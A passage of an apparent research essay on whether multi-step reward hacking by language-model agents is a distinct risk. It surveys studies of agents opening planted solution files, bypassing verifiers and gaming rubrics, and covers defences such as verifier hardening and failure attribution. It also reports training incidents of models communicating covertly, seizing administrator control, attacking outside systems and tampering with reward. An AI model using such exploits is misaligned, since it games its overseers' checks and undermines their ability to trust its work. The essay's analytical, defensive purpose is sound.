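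Hacking fell as the exploit became harder to reach. Two of the five models hacked in every run at the easiest level and never at any other. This fits Camera Dropbox, where the agent needed a longer optimization horizon to learn hacks that used more boxes. The drop is some evidence that longer exploits are not yet a bigger threat than short ones. But nobody trained these models on the games, and training might make a long exploit much easier to find.

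Cheating can also distort estimates of how long a task a model can handle. METR estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR's estimate for the model was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range METR considers reliable. Cheating must have accounted for many of the model's apparent successes, but we can't tell from these two figures how the rate of cheating changed with task length.

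### Hacks that start late and repeat

Roth and colleagues also had models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering all the previous games. They ran this sequence 20 times each with GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other two models in the study, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never hacked in this setting.

The three models often played several games before first opening the solution file. After a model had opened it once, it almost always opened it again in later games. In one run, Gemini noted that it had used a decrypted file to win the previous game and set out to test whether the same approach would work in the next.

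The behaviour that Roth and colleagues call "addictive" has simpler explanations. Once the model has found the file, using it again takes little effort. Some runs might also be more prone to hacking from the start. If half of the runs hacked in every game and half never did, the overall rate would be 50 percent, but the rate after a first hack would be 100 percent, even if hacking once had no effect on what the model did next.

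The late start also needs careful interpretation. If a model had a constant 5 percent chance of hacking in each game, the chance of at least one hack in ten games would be

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

A long run can therefore look eight times as likely to contain a hack as a single game, even if the model's behaviour never changes.

The experiment gives developers a good reason to test models over long periods, because a test of one game would miss many of these hacks. It is weaker evidence that the hacks are of a different kind, because the model repeats a short exploit many times and each game's exploit can succeed without the others. The model's parameters also stay fixed, so anything it learns between games comes from its memory, not further training.

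### What training on long tasks teaches

Studies of finished models cannot show whether training on long tasks teaches multi-step exploits. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) comes somewhat closer to showing this by comparing models before and after reasoning training, which uses RL to improve how a model reasons before it answers.

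In each of the study's eight settings, a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a sales assistant that is short of its quota can record an invalid sale. In another, a model has to summarise an article, but the file is empty and the check accepts any summary in the right format. In two others, a model has to write code that passes a set of tests, but one test expects a wrong answer.

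In all four pairs of models the researchers compared, the model with more reasoning training gamed the settings more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. Averaged across the models, gaming rose by 43 percent in the non-coding settings and by 301 percent, to about four times the original rate, in the coding ones. The researchers suggest that the increase was larger in coding because much of the training used coding problems.

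Some of the increase may reflect greater ability. Before reasoning training, the models made less progress in the more complicated settings, so they sometimes had no opportunity to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also lacked access to the leading models' training runs, so they could not tell how much of the gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much came from the general style of reasoning that training produces.

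The study does not resolve either question about length, because it includes no long coding or computer-use tasks and compares different amounts of reasoning training, not training on long and short tasks. Still, it shows that a model can become more willing to cheat across a range of fairly short tasks. If this willingness carries over to long tasks, some of the hacking there would need no special multi-step explanation, which would favour the ordinary-gaming view.

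Thaman found a much larger difference between two DeepSeek models that started from the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mostly by imitating examples after its initial training, exploited 0.6 percent of the standard tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to RL, exploited 13.9 percent. All of their training after the base model differed, so RL may not explain the whole gap. Thaman did not vary the length of the training tasks either.

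Evidence from training runs is more scattered. In the early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained agents on a mixture of tasks, models learned to look for existing solutions in their coding environments. Some retrieved a fix from the project's recorded history, and others copied a finished version of the code from a leftover build folder. These exploits arguably meet the definition of a multi-step hack, because the model had to both find the code and put it in the right place. But they are also familiar forms of copying, and the researchers recognised them and removed the leaked code.

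A more worrying case comes from OpenAI, where, according to Rogero, models in training spent over two months exploiting an internal system for managing software. They first used it to pass messages to each other, and later gained administrator control. OpenAI didn't know until the system crashed in early July 2026. The company removed the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system.

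This is the sort of extended, cooperative exploit that the distinct-risk view predicts, and Rogero argues that the training reinforced it. It is good evidence that such behaviour can arise and persist during real training. But without a comparable group of models trained on shorter tasks, we can't tell how much task length contributed, or whether models with a general habit of cheating would have done the same.

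*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) identifies this gap and calls multi-turn RL a natural next subject, because a model there might exploit the reward through a series of intermediate actions instead of one shortcut. The MONA experiments varied how many steps back a reward could reinforce actions while keeping the task the same, but only in two-step language tasks and on the small grid that Heath later reused.

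## Whether designers can foresee and close the loopholes

The ordinary-gaming view predicts that careful hardening will stop exploits from earning reward, even on tasks that take an agent many hours. The strongest evidence for this is *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of very long software projects in which agents often tried to cheat but never gained any reward from it.

### Twenty long projects and 132 failed bypasses

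The benchmark's 20 tasks include building a C compiler from scratch and rewriting Kubernetes, a large system for running programs across many machines, in a different programming language. The designers estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for a task, and they gave the agents 2 to 10 hours. They tested 13 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. Each combination tried every task five times, and none succeeded in more than 30 percent of its runs.

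A language model then read the record of each run and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 meant that the agent had begun something that looked like an exploit, such as probing the verifier. A score of at least 0.85 meant that it had submitted work containing a deliberate bypass. By these standards, agents attempted an exploit in 179 runs (13.8 percent) and submitted a bypass in 132 (10.2 percent), none of which earned any reward.

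Before release, the designers ran automatic checks on each task and told adversarial agents to look for ways to pass without doing the work. They found and patched 12 exploits this way. They cut off internet access in six tasks so that agents could not download a finished solution. They kept the hidden tests out of reach until scoring, when further checks looked for altered tools, altered test files and forbidden programs doing the work. If one of these checks found cheating, the run scored zero, however many ordinary tests the program passed. For some tasks that involved building an application, an AI agent also tried out the result in a browser.

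Every exploit attempt in the audit attacked something on the agent's own machine, so blocking the internet would not have been enough. About 1,500 steps into one run, after a lot of honest work, an agent had to write code to reject invalid files. It wrote a checker that looked genuine but used stored answers for the invalid examples in the visible tests. The designers consider this the most sophisticated bypass in the audit. It failed because the verifier rebuilt its tests from the official specification at scoring time, so the stored answers no longer matched.

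Despite this success, the designers argue that the usual practice of patching obvious shortcuts before release is less effective for long tasks. An agent with several hours can study the files and try one shortcut after another. A large task also needs a verifier with more parts, any of which may have a weakness. Cheating also saves more work, since exploit attempts used only 5 to 45 percent as many tokens as honest runs on the same task.

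None of these reasons depends on an exploit having several jointly necessary steps.

### What zero out of 132 rules out

Even if no bypass succeeded in 132 attempts, the true success rate could be above zero. Suppose each bypass had the same chance $p$ of earning reward, independently of the others. The highest value of $p$ that leaves a 5 percent chance of seeing no successes is given by

$$(1-p)^{132} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/132} \approx 0.022$$

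We can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 2.3 percent of such bypasses would succeed, based on the common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of attempts.

The attempts were not really independent, though. All 132 came from 10 of the 20 tasks, and the same models often tried similar tricks. In the extreme case where all attempts on a task succeed or fail together, there are only ten independent trials, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of 26 percent.

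A low success rate could also matter more in training than in a benchmark. If agents submitted bypasses in 10.2 percent of runs and 2.3 percent of those succeeded, 100,000 training runs would contain about 230 rewarded bypasses. Training would reinforce those successes and make similar attempts more common. The agents in the benchmark couldn't learn from one run to the next, so the result doesn't show whether the defences would still work against agents that could.

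The audit also counted a bypass as detected whenever it earned no reward. A run had to pass everything to earn reward, so some bypasses counted as detected may have failed without any defence catching them. The experiment shows that the tasks were hard to cheat on, but not how much each layer of defence contributed.

The bound covers only the exploits that the audit detected. If an agent cheated and neither the verifier nor the judge detected it, its run was counted as an honest success and is missing from the 132. The designers acknowledge that they have not measured how often this happened. These exploits worry Farquhar and colleagues most, because somebody has to notice a fault before it can be patched.

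### Benchmarks with weaker checks

Other designers have left more loopholes open. For *Terminal Wrench* (2026), Bercovich, Segal and colleagues examined 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks that test agents in a computer terminal. They told three leading models to pass the tasks without solving them as intended. After more than 40,000 trials and a second round of attacks on the most promising candidates, they confirmed that 331 of the tasks, about 18 percent, were hackable. The rate ranged from 12.9 to 24.0 percent across the benchmarks.

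These figures measure what models can do when asked to cheat, not how often they would cheat otherwise. They still show that ordinary review misses many loopholes, since all five benchmarks were already public. The exploits were specific to individual tasks, so designers could not remove them with one fix to the software that runs each benchmark.

Most of the exploits were simple. In 2,243 of the 3,632 successful hacks, the agent submitted a program that passed the tests but contained no real logic. A designer who saw such a program would know that the tests needed to be stricter.

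Detecting the hacks may be the harder part. When Bercovich and colleagues gave a language model the full records, including the agents' reasoning, it caught 82 percent of the hacks and wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest runs. When they gave it only the commands and their results, it caught 44 percent at the same false-alarm rate.

Similar flaws exist in tasks that developers use for training. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a model write incorrect solutions to 49 programming problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The existing tests accepted a wrong solution for 14 of them. The model passed the tests for nine problems in its first round of attempts, and for five more after seeing why its earlier attempts had failed.

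Rajan then looked at 134 earlier submissions to the benchmark. On average, they scored 14 points higher on the 14 flawed problems than on other problems that human programmers had rated as similarly difficult. Some of that difference may come from honest mistakes that weak tests let through, but a model in training would earn reward for those mistakes too.

### Repairing a check without breaking it

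Designers also need fixes that still accept honest solutions. Rajan tested this by having a language model write extra tests for 11 of the weaker problems. The correct solution failed 65 of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result. A developer who added them would have punished agents for doing the task properly.

Another model, which judged the new tests by reading them, approved the repairs for 10 of the 11 problems. When Rajan ran the tests against the correct solutions and discarded the bad ones, only 3 repairs remained. Letting the first model try again raised the number to 9. This is encouraging for tasks that come with a correct solution, but nobody has one for the open-ended research that Farquhar and colleagues worry about.

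In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process. They first moved the verifier to a separate machine that receives only the files the agent is supposed to produce. One model then attacks the verifier, and another repairs whatever the attacker exploits. Before accepting a repair, the system reviews it, replays known honest solutions and has a fresh agent try to solve the task. The attacker then tries the repaired version, and the cycle repeats for up to 15 rounds.

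The models doing this work were weaker than the ones that later tested the result. The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 5, one of the stronger models, when Zeng and colleagues told it to cheat on three sets of tasks. Each cell gives the rate before and after hardening:

| What the attacker knew | Terminal Bench | SETA | KernelBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 69.9% → 12.1% | 90.1% → 35.1% | 93.1% → 0.0% |
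| Publicly documented exploits | 95.4% → 5.2% | 98.7% → 15.9% | 67.9% → 0.0% |
| The verifier's code | 99.3% → 63.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 98.1% → 81.1% |

On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Opus 5's rate of honest success fell only from 93.1 to 91.2 percent with checks on each repair, but fell to 71.2 percent without them.

The middle row strongly supports the ordinary-gaming view, at least for exploits already documented. Hardening stopped nearly all of them on two of the three sets, although the repair system had never seen the list. On Terminal Bench and SETA, attackers with the list did worse than attackers without it, probably because they followed it to routes that no longer worked.

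The bottom row is much less reassuring. On KernelBench, where agents speed up programs for graphics processors, no attack succeeded without access to the verifier's code, but 81.1 percent succeeded with it. The verifier therefore had loopholes even when no attack found them. An agent in training wouldn't normally see the code, but it might learn something about the verifier from thousands of rewarded and unrewarded attempts, so its situation is probably between those in the top and bottom rows.

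More rounds of repair helped, but with diminishing returns. On Terminal Bench, Zeng and colleagues separated the verifier from the agent, but attackers who could read the verifier still succeeded 96.1 percent of the time. That rate fell to 76.8 percent after two rounds of repair, 67.0 percent after ten and 63.1 percent after fifteen. In one task, every repair exposed another way around the test, which the attacker found in the next round. Repairing the verifier only once, after collecting a batch of attacks, left the rate at 83.3 percent.

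Most of these tasks are far shorter than the ones in *SWE-Marathon*, yet designers still fail to foresee many exploits in them. This suggests that unforeseen loopholes are not limited to long chains of actions.

### Warnings about an exploit nobody has named

A developer can tell the model not to use loopholes instead of closing them. The instruction has to be general to cover exploits nobody has foreseen. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested how well such an instruction works.

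They took 89 terminal tasks and added a folder containing the reference solution and the hidden tests, as if someone had left it there by accident. Software recorded whether the agent opened the files. Five models attempted every task under five conditions, from no warning at all to an order not to read that folder. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent used the planted files:

| Model | No warning | "Don't hack" | Told of a leak | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read the folder |
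|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the models, the general warning cut hacking by roughly half, and naming the exploit nearly eliminated it. Gemini hacked more often after the general warning than with no warning, and still hacked in 16.3 percent of runs when the prompt forbade it to read the folder.

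Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a developer who knew the exact exploit could remove it. Judged by that condition, instructions are a weak defence against unforeseen exploits. Instructions can also have loopholes. In one run, GLM-5.2 had already run files from the folder and reasoned that the order not to read them didn't forbid running them.

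The first column probably overstates dishonesty. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't say agents must not read them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. But the software could detect only the planted exploits, so the true hacking rates may be higher.

This experiment tests exploits that the prompt didn't anticipate, but the researchers had planted them and they took little effort to use. Under the general warning, half of the first hacks occurred in the first quarter of the run. Agents seem to have come across the files while looking around. Warnings might have quite a different effect on a plan that builds up over many steps.

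### How much the model matters

Models differ greatly in how often they try to cheat, even on the same tasks. In *SWE-Marathon*, GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0 percent of its 200 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 percent of 200, and MiniMax M2.7 in none of 100. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks.

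An environment's loopholes determine what an agent can exploit, but how often it tries depends heavily on the model. Developers who can't find every loophole may still be able to train a model that rarely looks for one.

A low hacking rate in one test doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. The models hacked 78 to 100 percent of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, where passing the tests means violating the instructions, but at most 2 percent on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 used the planted files more often than the other three models but hacked least often on ImpossibleBench.

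### Changing the check during training

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained two identical models with different verifiers to test whether a better verifier changes what a model learns. None of the tests described above shows this.

The task was to find a rule that explains which trains go east. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it carries a red car. The weaker verifier checked only whether the answer gave the right direction for each train in the puzzle, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The stricter verifier renamed the trains and cars before checking, so a real rule still worked but a list of the old names did not.

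With the weaker verifier, a gap between the two checks' scores opened partway through training and kept growing, while with the stricter one it stayed near zero. Since only the verifier differed, this is clear evidence that closing a loophole can prevent a model from learning the hack. But the shortcut fits in one answer, and the researchers understood it well enough to design a check that defeats it.

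Helff and colleagues also found that finished models took this kind of shortcut far more often on complex puzzles. In total, the models they tested took 40 shortcuts on the ten easiest levels and 458 on the ten hardest. As in the shorter Wordle games, the extra difficulty added no steps, because the model gave a single answer at every level.

Only some verifier errors have this effect. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts, one in which training is robust to wrongly accepted answers and one in which it amplifies them. Which account holds may depend partly on whether the errors are consistent. If a verifier accepts 20 percent of wrong answers at random, a wrong answer earns a reward of 0.2 on average, while a correct one earns 1. If it always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, as it does when there is a loophole, that kind also earns 1, and training will favour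 it wherever it is easier to produce than a correct one.

Developers can look for such errors before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many unusual inputs to see which ones it wrongly accepts.

If a loophole remains, developers can still intervene during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (ICLR 2026) compares several such interventions on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers gave a penalty or a negative reward to runs in which they detected hacking. They also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the hack so that the model doesn't learn to do it unasked. With the best interventions, the model performed as well as one trained without the loophole and showed no significant increase in hacking. But results varied between training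 runs, and imperfect monitoring remained a problem. The researchers had also chosen the two hacks in advance, so they knew what the monitors should look for.

Even a strong verifier can be checking answers against an incomplete standard. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training in which a verifier marks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. Weak verifiers gave credit for criteria that answers only partly met, and the model learned to exploit this. Stronger verifiers substantially reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

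The researchers then compared answers from a model they had trained on medical questions with a strong verifier to answers from the original model. Three leading AI models served as judges. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without it. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

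AI judges make mistakes too, but a reversal that large is hard to dismiss. It also happened in answers to individual questions, where no early action set up a later reward. Better verification fixed most mistakes in applying the criteria, but the model could still exploit whatever the criteria omitted.

Designers may not learn about such omissions from the training data alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training does not help detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The record contains only the verifier's verdicts, which are the same for an accepted error and a correct answer. The paper proposes auditing some answers independently and using the results to correct the training, which worked in simple experiments where each episode was a single decision. This limit on foresight therefore does not require a long task either.

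### Anthropic's rollback

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking.

The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward that was supposed to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy from before these habits appeared, changed the environments and resumed training. This is close to what defenders of the ordinary-gaming view recommend, and it worked on behaviour that the designers hadn't intended to reward. But both habits were plainly visible in what the model wrote.

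By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April, it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged over 10 percent of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repair. Some flaws still escaped detection, and human reviewers dismissed others as false alarms after automatic monitors had flagged them.

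Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on some of its model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the fault, which affected 8 percent of environments. The arithmetic supports this. If each sample came from a randomly chosen environment, the chance of missing the fault in all 100 samples would be $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02 percent. But the same check would miss a flaw in one environment out of 10,000 about 99 percent of the time. Routine audits are therefore poor at finding rare faults, and even a rare exploit can spread once training starts to reward it.

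In the summer of 2026, models from several companies broke into outside computer systems during tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. Anthropic suspected that flaws it had failed to remove from its environments were partly responsible. To see what such flaws could do, it trained a model on 80 real environments that its monitoring or review had identified as hackable.

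In simulated tests, the resulting model tried to break out of its restricted environment and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic concluded that substantial reward hacking in training can lead a model to carry out long sequences of harmful actions in pursuit of a task.

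This is a reason to doubt that short hacks are less dangerous. Anthropic chose the 80 environments because they were hackable, not because their exploits took many steps. A model might therefore learn a general willingness to cheat from ordinary loopholes, then apply it over many steps in a situation no designer had considered. Anthropic admitted in a later analysis of its own incidents that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

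## Whether the step at fault can be found afterwards

Developers who fail to foresee an exploit can still look for it in the record of what the agent did. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this will always work, and their doubt covers two failures. An overseer might not notice that a run was bad, or might know it was bad, perhaps because a customer complained, but be unable to tell which of its 300 steps to penalise. Camera Dropbox shows that an overseer who has noticed a bad run is in a much better position than one who has noticed nothing, even without finding the step at fault.

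### Dividing the blame for a second box

The hack in Camera Dropbox combines two steps: blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. The table shows how many boxes earn reward with and without each step:

| | No second push | Second push |
|---|---|---|
| Camera clear | 1 | 1 |
| Camera blocked | 1 | 2 |

One way to measure a step's contribution is to remove it and see how much the reward falls. Removing either the blocking or the second push lowers the reward from boxes from 2 to 1. Each step therefore seems responsible for one point, or two in total, although the hack earned only one point more than an honest delivery.

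The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint gain, avoids this double counting. It adds the steps one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one adds. Blocking adds nothing if we count it before the second push, and 1 if we count it after:

$$\phi_{\text{block}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The second push also gets ½, so the shares now add up to the one point gained. If a hack had $n$ steps and needed all of them, removing any one would eliminate the whole gain, but each step's Shapley share would be only $1/n$. In a forty-step hack of this kind, each step would get 2.5 percent of the blame.

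An overseer doesn't need to divide the blame fairly between the steps to stop the hack, though. The twenty-move hack returns 1.80 and the ten-move delivery returns 0.90. Deducting one point for either blocking the camera or the second push lowers the hack's return to 0.80, as does deducting half a point for each. Deducting only one step's fair share of half a point would not be enough, because the hack would still return 1.30, more than the delivery.

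The choice of step matters more for honest runs. An honest agent might push its only box along the bottom row into the hole, and for a few moves that box blocks the camera's view of the hole. A penalty for blocking would punish this delivery, but a penalty for the second box would never affect an honest agent. The overseer should therefore look for a necessary step that honest runs don't contain, whatever its share of the blame. This is easier when a hack has several necessary steps, because the overseer can stop it at any of them.

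Ordinary RL then carries the penalty back to the earlier steps. If blocking the camera is move 6 of the twenty-move hack, a one-point deduction for the second push lowers the return from that move onwards from 1.85 to 0.85, which is less than the 0.95 an honest agent can expect when it is five moves from a delivery. Training now discourages the blocking move too, through the same mechanism that previously reinforced it.

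### Penalising the whole run

An overseer who can't identify any of the necessary steps can penalise the whole run. Suppose the agent attempts the task eight times and training compares the attempts, as in Group Relative Policy Optimization. Four attempts are ten-move deliveries that score 0.90 each. The other four are twenty-move hacks, and the overseer deducts three points from each, leaving each at −1.20. The average is −0.15, so each delivery is 1.05 above it and each hack is 1.05 below.

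In the simplest version of the method, every move gets credit or blame according to how its attempt scored compared with the average. An opening move that appears in all eight attempts gets equal credit and blame, which cancel out. The blocking move appears only in the hacks, so it gets only blame, and no one has to identify it as the step at fault.

This is less efficient than penalising the step at fault. Some harmless moves will appear more often in the hacks by chance, and a long run contains many such moves, so training needs more attempts to separate them from the moves at fault. If all eight attempts were hacks of the same length, they would all score the same, and comparing them would provide no training signal.

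The overseer also has to recognise enough of the bad runs. If the overseer catches a share $q$ of the hacks and deducts $P$ points from each, the hack stops paying on average when

$$1.80 - qP < 0.90 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \frac{0.90}{P}$$

A three-point penalty works if the overseer catches more than 30 percent of the hacks, and a nine-point penalty if the overseer catches more than 10 percent. But larger penalties do more harm to honest runs that the overseer wrongly flags. The calculation also assumes that every hack is equally likely to be caught. If the overseer never catches one version of the hack, that version still earns the full 1.80.

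Developers can therefore train away a hack by penalising whole runs, without knowing which step to blame. But to learn what to repair in the environment, someone has to find the trick in the record.

### How often judges name the right step

Researchers have measured how well AI judges can find the step at fault in ordinary failures, where an agent tried to do a task and got it wrong. The judge is told at the start that the run failed, so these tests measure whether it can find the step, not whether it would notice the problem. They are only an indirect guide to reward hacking, where the run appears to have succeeded.

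*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 records of teams of AI agents failing to answer questions. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They counted an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and chose the earliest when there were several.

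Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built a similar benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures. Their records include what each agent was shown as well as what it produced. Both groups compared judges that read the whole log at once with judges that read it one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. The table shows how often each method named the exact step when the judge also had the correct answer to the task:

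| How the judge reads the log | Who&When, automatically built teams | Who&When, hand-built team | TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | – |
| All at once | 12.5% | 5.3% | 28.1% |
| One step at a time | 25.5% | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| Repeatedly choosing one half | 24.0% | 6.9% | 12.9% |

The best method in Who&When identified the step at fault only 14.2 percent of the time, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer provided. Judges were much better at naming the agent responsible, at 53.5 percent. On the automatically built teams, whose runs lasted at most ten steps, judges that read the whole log at once were worse than guessing at identifying the step.

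The two benchmarks gave different results on whether a judge does better when it sees the whole run. Chen and colleagues suggest that their logs were long enough to overload a judge that kept adding steps to its prompt. Even in Who&When, the judge that read the whole run got close to the error more often. On the hand-built team's logs, it came within five steps 43.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.6 percent for the judge that went step by step. A judge that stops at the first apparent mistake can miss the start of a multi-step hack, because the early step may look ordinary until a later one exploits it.

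The benchmarks also define the right answer differently. Chen and colleagues blame the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch an earlier agent's mistake and misses it, they blame the later agent. In Camera Dropbox, the Who&When rule would pick the blocking move, because it is the earliest step whose correction prevents the hack. Chen and colleagues' rule would pick the push that sends the second box into the hole, because until then the agent could still leave that box alone. Both answers are reasonable, but a judge that gave one would score zero under the other rule.

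Some of the labels may be wrong under any rule. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 26 of the 58 hand-built runs in Who&When hit the same software crash when a content filter rejected a request. In nearly all of these runs, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. One of the agents is still labeled as at fault in the benchmark.

### Length, dependence or a weak judge

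Judges might fail because runs are long, because the steps depend on one another, or because the judges aren't good enough. The benchmarks contain some evidence about each explanation, but none varies the three factors separately.

Accuracy at finding the step at fault falls as logs get longer. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues sorted the hand-built team's logs by length, the accuracy of all three methods dropped to nearly zero on the longest logs, which ran from 93 to 130 steps. Part of that drop is due to there being more steps to choose from, since a random guess is right 10 percent of the time in a ten-step run and 1 percent in a hundred-step run.

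Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 failures that averaged 156 steps. In one, a travel-planning agent mistook nightly prices for the total cost of a two-night stay. Later checks corrected another part of the budget but kept the wrong price. Five existing methods identified the exact step at fault in 2.8 to 13.2 percent of these runs, compared with 30.4 to 36.4 percent in Who&When with the same judge model. Zhang, Feng and colleagues caution that the tasks also differ, so length alone may not explain the gap.

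Researchers improved the results without changing the runs, which is stronger evidence that the judges were weak. Zhang, Feng and colleagues raised accuracy on their long runs from 13.2 to 24.1 percent with a method that first retrieves suspicious steps, then checks whether the error was already present in an earlier instruction. In TraceElephant, a judge that could search the records identified the right step in 17 percent of cases when given only the agents' outputs, and in 30 percent when also given their inputs and the system's design. Letting the judge rerun the system from a suspected step raised this to 33 percent.

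But an improvement on short runs may not carry over to long ones. *FALAT* (2026) traces how each step depends on earlier ones. Its best version found the exact step at fault in 29.1 percent of the hand-built team's runs in Who&When, compared with 18.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, the best model working alone. On the long runs in *LongRCA Bench*, FALAT used a different model and came last with 2.8 percent.

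Human experts often disagree too. When two people annotated the same long run, they chose the same step 40.3 percent of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1 percent of the time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark every faulty step in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three experts, and 56.1 percent were marked by only one. In one example, the experts disagreed about whether the agents should have searched the web before writing code, and therefore about where the run first went wrong.

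The study attributes the poor results to earlier benchmarks accepting only one answer, and argues that the judges are capable enough. It scored each judge from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked the steps that experts had marked. For the hand-built systems, the best single model scored 0.44, which is clearly better than the 0.13 for a random ranking but still far from a perfect score.

Some of the tools also assume a single cause. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells its judge to find the "SINGLE critical step" and to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates. The benchmark Who&When Pro is built so that this assumption holds. According to *ReCast* (2026), the designers inserted errors into successful runs, one error at a time, and kept only the 12,326 cases where the run then failed. This gives much better evidence of the cause than an expert's opinion, but it can't show how judges handle two steps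 that cause harm only together. *DeFA* (2026) also notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer, even though each has only one inserted error.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished record alone. They want researchers to restore the agent to a point in the run, change only the suspected part of its history, and let the run continue. The loan experiment used a similar test, in which changing an applicant's nationality exposed what reading the summaries had missed.

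Such tests can mislead if the saved copies are incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment and restored them from copies that seemed identical to the originals. When the environment's tools failed at random 5 percent of the time, 9 of the restored copies behaved differently from the original run. At a failure rate of 20 percent, 20 did. The copies had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they included it, all 24 matched the original run.

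With reliable copies, a developer could test ten suspected steps in ten reruns, removing a different step each time. This would reveal every step the hack needed. Dividing the blame fairly among the steps could take $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ reruns, one for each combination of steps, but a developer doesn't need to do that just to stop the hack.

Weak judges and missing information therefore explain a good part of the low accuracy, and the length of the run probably lowers it further. When steps depend on each other, several of them can correctly be called the step at fault, however good the judge is. This makes it harder to identify a single step at fault, but not much harder to choose one to penalise. Evidence that overseers fail to notice that a run is bad would give more support to the view that multi-step reward hacking is a distinct risk.

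### Recognising that a run was bad

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested whether AI judges could detect reward hacks. They had a Claude model write realistic coding sessions between a user and an agent, averaging about 26 messages. After three software engineers reviewed the sessions, 517 remained, of which 268 contained a reward hack and 249 did not.

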